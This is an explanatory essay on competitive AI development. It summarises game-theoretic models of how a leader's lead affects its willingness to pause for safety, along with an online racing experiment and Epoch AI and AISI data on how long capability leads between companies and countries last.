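The states' choices depend on the risk of full deployment. If the risk is below about 17%, they deploy fully whether they are ahead, behind or tied. Between about 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the follower waits because deploying is too risky. Above about 20%, the leader can wait as well.

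The disaster risks in this table again come from solving the model.

| Risk of full deployment | Leader | Follower | Both, if tied | Disaster risk with a clear leader | Disaster risk when tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Deploys fully | Deploys fully | Deploy fully | 11% | 11% |
| 16% | Deploys fully | Deploys fully | Deploy fully | 17% | 17% |
| 18% | Deploys partly | Waits | Deploy fully | 9% | 19% |
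| 25% | Waits | Waits | Deploy partly | 4% | 9% |

Once the follower stops gambling, a clear lead is less than half as dangerous as a tie. The simple rule for one attempt predicts that the follower stops at a risk of 15%, close to the 17% in the full model.

The leader deploys partly at 18% but waits at 25%, even though the risk of partial deployment is 5% in both cases. At 18%, both states would deploy fully if the follower caught up, so the leader tries to win before that can happen. At 25%, they would deploy only partly, so the leader has less to fear from a tie and can wait until it reaches level 3.

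The table also shows that safety research can backfire. If researchers reduce the risk of full deployment from 18% to 16%, both states start deploying fully and the overall risk rises from 9% to 17%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. A larger improvement would still help, since if full deployment carried a risk of 5%, the overall risk could hardly be worse than the original 9%.

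Higher enmity makes the follower willing to deploy at higher levels of risk. With an enmity of 0.6 and everything else unchanged, it keeps deploying until the risk of full deployment reaches about 31%, and the overall risk peaks at about 33% instead of 18%. Reducing enmity never raises the risk in this model, but changing the gap or the safety of the technology can.

The main results still hold if a disaster harms only the state that causes it, or if there are more than two states. Similar results hold if even the highest knowledge level carries some risk. With three states, two leaders and one follower can be safer than a single leader or a three-way tie if enmity and the strength of the weak technology are intermediate.

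Other assumptions matter more for AI. The model has only three knowledge levels, so a gap is always a whole step, and the model can't show how many months of lead would be dangerous. Research always moves at the same speed and costs nothing, so a follower can't try harder or save money by quitting. The leader also can't end the race just by getting far enough ahead. Stafford and colleagues expect that if it could, effort and corner-cutting would be greatest around the point where the follower gives up.

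### Keeping pace

A follower can also copy its rival's precautions. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modeled a population of developers who race in pairs and imitate the most successful strategies. Some developers always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others start safely and then repeat their rival's last choice.

Unsafe developers in this model are *v* times as fast as safe ones, but they may suffer a setback and lose everything with probability *p*. Suppose the final prize is near and worth far more than any earnings along the way. If everyone is unsafe, prizes arrive *v* times as quickly, but a developer keeps its share only with probability 1 − *p*. The group is therefore better off being safe if *v*(1 − *p*) < 1, or

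*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

Unsafe behavior nevertheless prevails until the risk is much higher. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. If both kinds of rival are equally common, being safe pays better only when 1/2 > *v*(1 − *p*)(1 + 1/2), or

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

With *v* = 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off if everyone were careful, but imitation leads them to be reckless. Developers who copy their rival's last choice don't change either limit.

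In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people recruited online play a game based on this kind of race. Participants played in pairs, each as a company, and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a participant forward by one step and an unsafe one by 1.5 steps. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had taken more steps won a prize worth £2.

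The winner could still suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The risk of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played unsafe in two thirds of the rounds had a 40% risk of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected participants to choose safe development more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a participant's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. Participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, and 64% of the time in a 10% group that the researchers added later.

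The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, leaving out the first round. The rival's previous move mattered most. In a simple version of their analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if that move was unsafe. People may thus match a rival's recklessness to keep pace, even when a setback would hurt only themselves.

The evidence about being ahead or behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both participants had played safe, each step of lead reduced a participant's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048). Without a control for the participant's choice in the first round, the coefficient was −0.238 and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.113).

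The effect also disappeared for leaders who had just played unsafe. Their coefficient was 0.466 higher, which gives −0.296 + 0.466 = +0.170 if the rival had played safe. When the researchers looked at position without separating these cases, being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play (+0.106, *p* < 0.1), as expected, because participants get ahead by making unsafe choices. The experiment didn't assign leads at random, so it can't separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that led to it.

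The rules of the game also gave followers a reason to be reckless that was unrelated to fear of losing. Only the winner, or both participants in a tie, could suffer a setback, so someone who was sure to lose risked nothing by playing unsafe and earned more in every round. In a real AI race, though, a disaster might hurt the losers as much as the winner.

A game like this can show how individuals respond to a rival when the experimenter controls the payoffs, but not how often an AI company would cut corners. Companies have boards, regulators and reputations, usually face more than one competitor, and compete for much longer than 20 minutes. Participants also couldn't leave the race and still collect their bonus, so the experiment didn't test whether a large gap discourages followers. Every participant had a rival, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the unsafe play was due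 to competition.

### What a gambling follower means for the leader

In the race with an enmity of 0.95, the follower's attempts account for about 37 percentage points of the 41% disaster risk. The leader deploys only partly, and its attempts add about 3 points. More caution from the leader would do little to reduce the risk from the follower.

A follower can also make the leader reckless. In the race with an enmity of 0.3 and a full-deployment risk of 16%, the leader would deploy only partly if it knew the follower would wait, and the overall risk would be about 9%. But the follower is willing to deploy, so the leader deploys fully to get the first try. It wants to win, and also to end the race before the follower can cause a disaster. The overall risk rises to 17%, and the leader's own attempts account for about 16 percentage points of it. Stafford and colleagues compare this to preventive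 attacks, where a state strikes early because it fears what its opponent will do later.

They mention the atomic bomb as a case where fear of a rival helped persuade a leader to accept a risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb can't explain the test, though, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

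A leader might make the follower less dangerous by getting so far ahead that the follower gives up, or by letting it catch up so that it no longer needs to gamble. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating either as a general recommendation, and think it may be better to reduce enmity or persuade both sides not to deploy. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries with a follower that agrees to hold back.

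The danger from a follower also affects how a leader can use its lead for safety. A follower that is far behind may have given up, but it can become a serious competitor again while the leader pauses. If enmity is high, it may start gambling before it catches up, and well before the leader has used up its lead.

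## When a leader pauses and when it keeps racing

A larger lead can make a leader less willing to slow down. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh found this in their paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two competing firms.

### A race against a rising safety threshold

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, which they can change at any moment. A firm at speed 1 is racing, and a firm at speed 0 is *pausing*. The *safety threshold* is the capability that current safety knowledge can handle without added risk of disaster. It rises at a constant speed *g* below 1, so a racing firm outruns it. A firm that is *pacing* advances at speed *g* and stays level with the threshold.

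When the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The risk depends on how far that firm is above the threshold, not on the other firm's capability. Pausing doesn't end the risk immediately, because a system above the threshold stays dangerous until safety knowledge catches up.

Both firms earn profits continuously as long as no disaster occurs. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by *α* (alpha), and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by a smaller amount, *β* (beta). The race has no finish line, so a firm earns more for as long as it is ahead. Both firms discount future profits at a rate of *r*.

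### How dangerous racing has to be

A firm that starts at the threshold and races moves further above it, so its risk changes over time. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this risk as the *effective hazard*, the constant risk of disaster per unit of time that would make racing forever as valuable as it is under the actual risk. Because firms care more about early profits than late ones, early danger affects the effective hazard most. An impatient firm may therefore have a lower effective hazard than a patient one with the same technology.

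Suppose both firms are level with each other and with the threshold. If both race instead of pacing, each firm's own progress adds (1 − *g*)*α* to the growth of its profit, but its rival's progress takes away (1 − *g*)*β*. Racing together is better for them than pacing together if the effective hazard is below

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

Now suppose the rival will race forever, whatever the firm does. The rival's progress then costs the firm the same whether it races or paces, so racing adds the full (1 − *g*)*α*. The firm does better by racing if the effective hazard is below

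(1 − *g*)*α*.

These two cutoffs divide the possible races into three ranges.

| Effective hazard | What firms that start level at the threshold can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing |

In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. They can sustain it if each firm paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever if the other ever speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh also found cases where firms do even better by taking turns advancing above the threshold.

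Greater danger, more patience and faster safety research all favor pacing. Faster safety research helps because pacing firms then give up less growth. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. The effective hazard may fall too, but proportionally no more than the cutoffs do. But if risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, some firms will still race even when *g* is almost 1.

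### A leader with a small lead

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The leader's capability is 0.20, which is the safety threshold, and the follower's is 0.10. Since the top speed is 1, the capability gap of 0.10 is also a lead of 0.10 units of time.

If the leader paces while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.20 units of time, with no risk of disaster during this period. Whether the leader benefits from slowing down depends on what the firms do next.

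| What the leader does | What both firms do after catch-up | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races immediately | The follower never catches up | 0.3448 |
| Paces until the follower catches up | Race | 0.3396 |
| Paces until the follower catches up | Pace | 0.3699 |

The values are multiples of the leader's initial profit per unit of time. The last one follows from the model's formulas.

The leader loses 1.5% by slowing down against a follower that never stops, because it gives up its lead for a short period of safety. It gains 7% by slowing down if both firms would pace once the follower catches up. A leader that is unsure what the follower will do should slow down if it sees at least a 17% chance that the follower will pace. The leader loses little by giving up a small lead, so it needs little trust in the follower.

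The follower has a reason to race until it catches up, even if it wants to pace afterwards. If the follower took longer to catch up, the leader would wait longer for the benefits of pacing together and might race instead.

The leader can also prefer racing even when racing is very dangerous. In this example, racing has about an 80% chance of leading to disaster within one unit of time. The leader accepts this risk because it wants its profits soon and counts only its own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

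These numbers don't describe a real market. If the firms discount profits at 10% a year, a discount rate of 3 makes one unit of time 30 years long, and the leader is three years ahead. The example shows why the follower's later behavior matters, but not how many months of lead a real developer would give up.

### Why a wider gap can discourage a pause

Fudenberg and Koh plot the leader's best choice at each capability gap and distance above the threshold, with *g* = 0.9 and the effective hazard just above the upper cutoff. For a leader above the threshold, a wider gap can change the best choice from pausing to racing, but never the reverse. If the leader pauses with a wider gap, the follower takes longer to catch up. During that time, the leader gives up growth and loses profits as the follower progresses, and the two firms start pacing together later.

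The same thing happens in the earlier example with *g* = 0.5. The table below gives the furthest point above the threshold at which the leader is still willing to slow down, assuming both firms would pace once they were both at the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh did not publish these figures, but they follow from the model's formulas.

| Capability gap | Furthest distance at which the leader slows down |
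|---|---|
| 0 (tied) | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | None (the leader races even from the threshold) |

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a wider gap makes the leader safer. The winner gets the same prize whether it wins narrowly or easily, so the leader can trade any lead it doesn't need for safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, however, every bit of lead earns extra profit, and the follower keeps racing until it catches up. The leader therefore has to give up its whole lead before the two can pace together.

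*Racing to the Precipice* models a situation closer to a race to build one decisive system, while *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models one closer to a market where companies sell AI products year after year.

If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold paces no matter how far behind the follower is. A leader already above the threshold may still race a little further before it pauses.

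### Why a leader far above the threshold keeps racing

If the leader is far enough above the threshold, it races regardless of the gap. Pausing would not make its existing system safe until the threshold rose to that system's level. In the example with *g* = 0.5, firms 0.65 above the threshold would have to wait 1.3 units of time and would have only about a 7% chance of avoiding disaster during the wait. They are likely to lose everything whether or not they pause, so they race to earn higher profits before that happens.

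A leader that plans to use its lead for safety therefore shouldn't wait until its AI is far beyond what safety research can handle. By then, it may still be the same number of months ahead but have less reason to pause.

This result depends on where the danger comes from. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes between *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of a given capability, and *step hazard*, the danger of training a more capable one. During a pause, there is no step hazard, but state hazard continues. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes only state hazard. If most of the danger comes from training new models, even a leader far above the threshold can make itself much safer by pausing.

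### When rivals can't see each other's progress

So far, both firms could see each other's capability. But real developers use new models internally before releasing them. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm deploys each new model after a fixed lag, *L*. The model becomes visible to the rival, and starts to earn profits and create risk, only when it is deployed.

Suppose two firms are pacing and one secretly starts to race. The other firm doesn't notice for *L* units of time, and by then the first firm is ahead by *L*(1 − *g*). The second firm can then race too, but it never closes this gap if the first keeps racing.

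If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain pacing at any lag. Above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it at every lag, because a firm doesn't benefit from racing even if its rival races. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. The next table shows the longest such lag for *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, when the risk is the same at every distance above the threshold and the effective hazard therefore equals the actual hazard. The figures again follow from the published formulas.

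| Effective hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

The more dangerous racing is, the more secrecy the firms can tolerate. But even a short lag doesn't guarantee pacing, because racing is a possible outcome at every lag in this version of the model.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. An outside evaluator, such as the research organization METR, could work inside the company and report on models before release. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that public knowledge of capabilities can raise the risk, but teams in its model choose only once, so they can't use the information to catch a rival breaking an agreement.

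A firm that slows down also needs its rival to notice. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can stop but not restart. The firm that stops first falls behind until its rival finds out, and it is still exposed to the danger its rival creates. If finding out usually takes too long, both firms may race forever, even though this makes disaster certain. If firms find out quickly enough, they always stop eventually.

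Whether the firms stop also depends on how strongly each suspects that its rival will never stop. If this suspicion is strong enough, both firms always race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race forever. Modest improvements in detection speed can then make an immediate stop harder to sustain, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile again.

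### Whether a worse disaster slows the race

In both of these models, firms hold back if the danger is great enough. In Tan's (2026) *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, however, a larger disaster doesn't deter two players racing for artificial general intelligence, because it harms both of them no matter who causes it.

For example, suppose deploying the system is worth 10 to the winner but carries a 20% chance of a disaster in which each player loses 100. Each player's expected loss from disaster is 20, whichever of them deploys. A player that deploys first can therefore expect 10 − 20 = −10, while one that lets its rival deploy can expect −20. So the player deploys, even though neither would lose anything if nobody did. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the disaster gets worse.

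This argument assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and that its system is just as dangerous, which is plausible in a close race. But if the follower is two years behind, the leader can avoid the risk for up to two years by waiting, and safety research may reduce the danger in the meantime. The loss from disaster then no longer cancels out when the leader compares pausing with racing. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that countries can cooperate if the expected damage is greater than the advantage of being first. In that study, the countries decide whether to cooperate before the race begins, while Tan's players are already racing.

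*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading and a lagging state deciding whether to build superintelligence. The smaller the advantage of being first, the less severe a loss of control has to be for both to prefer a pause. Moderate doubt that superintelligence is possible also makes a pause more attractive, because neither side can be sure there is anything to win. If both are certain that it is possible and don't worry enough about a catastrophe, they both race, the leader because it is confident and the laggard because it is desperate.

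### Leaders without a close rival

A leader may also race when no rival is close. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader at the threshold with a follower that could never catch up would race whenever the effective hazard is below the upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*. At an effective hazard of 0.9 in the earlier example, this leader races, while two tied firms could pace. It races because it earns more when its own system improves, even though it would stay in front anyway.

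*Racing to Ruin* compares firms that face a competitor with a firm whose rival has made no progress. Only advancing creates risk in this model, so a firm that stops is safe if its rival has stopped too. The firm without competition keeps advancing until the danger of going further outweighs the proportional increase in its profit. In the first market in the table below, better technology lowers production costs. In the second, the more advanced firm gets a larger share of customers. The risks of disaster and the distances for the second market follow from the model's formulas.

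| Market | Furthest advance without competition | Furthest advance with competition | Disaster risk without competition | Disaster risk with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better technology lowers costs | 0.51 | 0.59 | 23% | 25% |
| Better technology wins market share | 1.91 | 3.47 | 44% | 78% |

Removing the competitor makes little difference in the market where better AI creates new profits by itself, but prevents almost half of the risk in the market where developers mainly take customers from each other. A lead therefore removes more of the pressure in the second kind of market.

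#### Discounting, harm to others and the contest

Gan estimated how much each source of pressure contributes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His scenario has three equally advanced companies. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, and the chance of catastrophe during that time is 75%. Both numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

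Gan calculated how much another month of delay would have to reduce the risk before a company accepted it. He measured risk as *cumulative hazard*, which adds up the risk from each month. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. With *N* companies, the required reduction is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

The monthly discount rate is *r*, *κ* (kappa) measures how much each month of head start improves a company's odds of winning, and *π* (pi) is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, a racing company will delay only if each month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.083, or 8.3%.

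| Source of pressure | Required reduction per month of delay |
|---|---|
| Discounting: later profits are worth less | 0.25% |
| Harm to others: each company counts only a third of the losses it may cause the three companies | 0.50% |
| Contest: an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning | 7.5% |

If the three companies chose a common speed, discounting would be their only remaining reason to hurry, so they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of just 0.25%.

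A large enough lead would remove the contest part, because a leader that is certain to win can't improve its chances by arriving earlier. Discounting and harm to others would remain, and they add up to 0.75%. Gan's own "no contest" case is different because he assumed that the prize doesn't depend on who arrives first.

His formulas also show how long a lead would have to be. Let *p* be the leader's chance of winning. In his main scenario, the contest part for the leader is

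9*κp*(1 − *p*)/(1 + 3*p*).

For a leader with two equally advanced followers, this gives the following results. They are not in Gan's paper.

| Lead | Leader's chance of winning | Required reduction per month of delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 8.3% |
| 6 months | 44% | 7.9% |
| 12 months | 55% | 7.0% |
| 24 months | 75% | 4.6% |
| 36 months | 88% | 2.7% |

A one-year lead removes only about a sixth of the pressure from the contest. The leader still has a 45% chance of losing, so it would gain almost as much from another month's lead as it would in a tie. If arriving first had more effect on who wins, the same lead would make victory more certain and remove more of the pressure. The table therefore depends on *κ*, which nobody has measured.

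The contest's contribution to the total risk is less clear than its share of the required reduction. The contest and each company's disregard for the harm to the others strengthen each other, so the contest's contribution depends on which is removed first. The risk of catastrophe is 75% if the companies race and 6% if they choose a common speed. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which achieves 91% of the possible improvement. If companies first take full account of the harm their own research may do to the others, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that contributes only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%.

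In a less dangerous scenario, where going at full speed carries a 25% risk, the average falls to 44%. Harm to others then explains more of the risk than the contest does, and a large lead would slow the leader less.

Gan's figures for harm to others include only the three companies' losses, not those of everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe. The common speed he uses for comparison also leaves these people out. A leader that ignores them has a reason to go too fast even if it has no competitors.

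#### Underestimated risk and commercial pressure

A leader that thinks the danger is small has little reason to use its lead for safety. If the risk at full speed were 10%, another month of delay would lower cumulative hazard by only 0.63% in Gan's scenario, less than the 0.75% that companies require even without a contest, so they would keep racing. They would do the same if the real risk were 75% but they believed it was 10%. Discounting and harm to others are enough to make companies race at full speed when the risk is below about 11.8%.

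A leader may also hurry for commercial reasons. Tan points to several safety researchers who resigned from leading AI companies in 2024, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. They worried that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. These resignations don't show what a company would do without close rivals, because OpenAI had several at the time.

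Investors might add to this pressure by demanding faster returns. Gan assumed a discount rate of 3% a year. If investors' demands raised it to 12%, companies would require a reduction of 3% per month of delay when there is no contest, up from 0.75%. A leader under this much pressure would turn down many of the delays that its lead allows.

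## How large leads are and what shrinks them

Leads between AI companies have usually lasted weeks or months. The most detailed public record is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, which combines many test results into one score per model. The scale is set so that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, scores 150. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

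A simple way to measure a lead is to count the days from a model's release until a rival releases one that matches it. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The first model from another company to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, which scored 153.1 and beat GPT-5 by three points. By release dates, OpenAI's lead was at most 103 days. It was probably shorter, because Google likely passed GPT-5's score of about 150 some time earlier.

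If no rival has caught up yet, the difference in scores gives a rough estimate of the lead. At 14 points a year, a two-point gap equals 2/14 of a year, or about seven weeks. But the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, runs from 159.0 to 164.9, which is about five months of progress.

### Time at the top

According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months. From February 2024 to June 2026, first place changed hands 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

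In eight of the 17 changes of first place in Epoch AI's table, a model lost to a newer one from the same company. OpenAI led for 216 days in 2025 with four models in a row, although Google overtook the third of them, GPT-5, only 103 days after its release. A company that keeps releasing better models can stay in first place for much longer than the time its rivals need to catch up with any one of them, but it loses that advantage when it pauses.

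The table below compares the two measures for some of the models that set a record. The figures are calculated from the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's table.

| Model | Released | Days at the top | Days until a rival scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | 104 | 104 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 55 | 216 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 61 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 23 | 23 |
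| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 56 | 126 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 49 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 47 | 47 |

For the 16 record-setting models from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the median time until a rival scored higher was 90 days, almost twice the median time a model stayed at the top. Even so, only four of the 16 leads were long enough for a four-month testing program.

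Small differences in score can greatly change the measured length of a lead. No rival scored higher than o3 for 216 days, but xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of it after 84 days. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so o3's lead may have been less than three months.

### Leads over open-weight models

An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The strongest models are closed, so users can reach them only through the developer's own service.

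In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it compared the best open-weight model with earlier closed models and found the last date on which the top closed model was not significantly better. This method shortens the estimated lag, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up even if its score is a little lower. If its score has to be higher, the average lag is six months. The average gap of 8 points also suggests a longer lag, since the frontier takes almost seven months to rise that far.

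Developers of open-weight models may also tune them more heavily for well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of this difference may arise because the companies that host open-weight models for testing don't always run them at full quality.

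The lag matters most for dangerous skills. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models from four months before it, and V4-Pro like one from five months before.

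AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier. AISI estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

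Open-weight models may not match today's best closed models within seven months. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from November 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI had seen, and AISI did not know whether open-weight models would repeat them. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put a newer model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's own cyber index. The lag may have grown since July, or the two sets of tests may differ.

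### Leads between the United States and China

American companies have built every model at the top of the index since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed them by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The data run only to about the end of 2025.

A more recent case is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. It scores 157.3 in Epoch AI's table, between the models OpenAI released on 5 February and 5 March. This puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier.

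The size of a lead depends heavily on the test used to measure it. The blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 lagged by only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives more weight to everyday coding and office tasks. In a joint British and American government evaluation of offensive cyber tasks, Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model so far but still well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

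Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents Kimi K3 as a sign of how quickly such a lead can shrink, because it rivaled the best American models on key tests ten weeks after his statement. But those tests mostly covered coding and other general work, so they provide little evidence about Amodei's claim. The government evaluation is better evidence, and it is consistent with a substantial American lead in cyberattack capabilities.

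A small gap in scores can correspond to a lead of several months. The best American and Chinese models differed by only 2.7% in Stanford University's AI Index, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). On the ECI, two models a few percent apart can be half a year apart.

All of these lags are backward-looking, so they equal the lead only if the follower keeps to the leader's earlier pace. scaling01 instead forecast when Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview. If Moonshot stayed on its own trend, it would do so about 8.6 months after the model's April release. The trend for the best Chinese models as a group gave 11 months. Both forecasts extend a straight line through a few data points, and a single unusually good model could considerably shorten the time to catch up.

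### What public rankings leave out

Public rankings omit models that developers have so far used only internally, including those they never release. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 for selected partners only. scaling01 notes that Anthropic employees had been using a version of it since 24 February.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro took first place on the public index on 5 March. If the version Anthropic already had was as strong as the one scaling01 later estimated at 161 points, OpenAI took the public lead more than a week after Anthropic had built a better model. Nobody outside the companies can be sure, because early versions may have been weaker and OpenAI had presumably been using GPT-5.4 Pro internally as well.

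The error can go in either direction. If a leader keeps a finished model for *h*₁ months before release and the follower keeps its own for *h*₂ months, the real lead is

public lead + *h*₁ − *h*₂.

Suppose a rival releases its model three months after the leader does. If the leader tested its model for four months before release and the rival tested for only one, the real lead is six months. If the leader tested for one month and the rival for four, they finished their models at the same time.

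A careful leader can look less advanced than it is, and may even seem to be behind when it is ahead. A public ranking that understates the lead gives the follower too little reason to give up, and may tempt the leader's investors to demand a faster release.

### Publication and staff moves

A follower catches up faster when it can use the leader's work instead of repeating it. One way is to read what the leader publishes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although public information about it was limited.

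Knowing that something is possible can also help competitors catch up. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret, but several companies built reasoning models within months. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 130 days after that early version. R1 scored higher than the early versions of o1 but lower than the full version from December. Epoch AI roughly estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computing power that o1 did.

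Researchers also carry knowledge when they change jobs, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. It is hard to say how many months this saves a follower, because leading companies gain knowledge this way too. They pay more and often hire their rivals' best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

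Copying takes time even when the follower knows exactly what to do. A new training run might last three months, to use Epoch AI's example, and the leader keeps making progress during that time. The leader can also copy useful ideas that followers publish. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copied ideas could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, which is roughly what many Chinese and open-weight developers face.

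### Open weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up its lead at that level of capability, at least over anyone with the hardware to run the model. It can't undo the release later, because copies will already be on other people's computers. AISI points out that users can also remove the model's safeguards.

A follower that publishes its weights affects the leader less directly. If the best open-weight model is six months behind, a company that was two years behind can download it and be six months behind as well. The leader is as far ahead of its nearest rival as before, but it now has many more rivals at about the same distance. They can use the model to speed up their own research, and any of them might make the next breakthrough.

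How long companies keep publishing their models' weights is a business decision. Several Chinese companies started publishing weights after R1 did well, but Alibaba has since moved towards closed releases, and Meta has wavered between open and closed ones. If the strongest followers stopped publishing, weaker ones could fall much further behind.

### Distillation

A follower can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers. Developers call this *distillation*. The follower needs only an account with the leader's service and a way to collect enough answers, not the leader's weights.

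Researchers have tested distillation with R1, whose weights are public, by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series on its answers. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94% on a mathematics test, compared to 97% for R1, and 62% on a set of difficult science questions, compared to 72% for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 34% on the science questions, so distillation can't transfer all of R1's abilities to a very small model.

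About four billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distill R1. In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models, and Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens this way.

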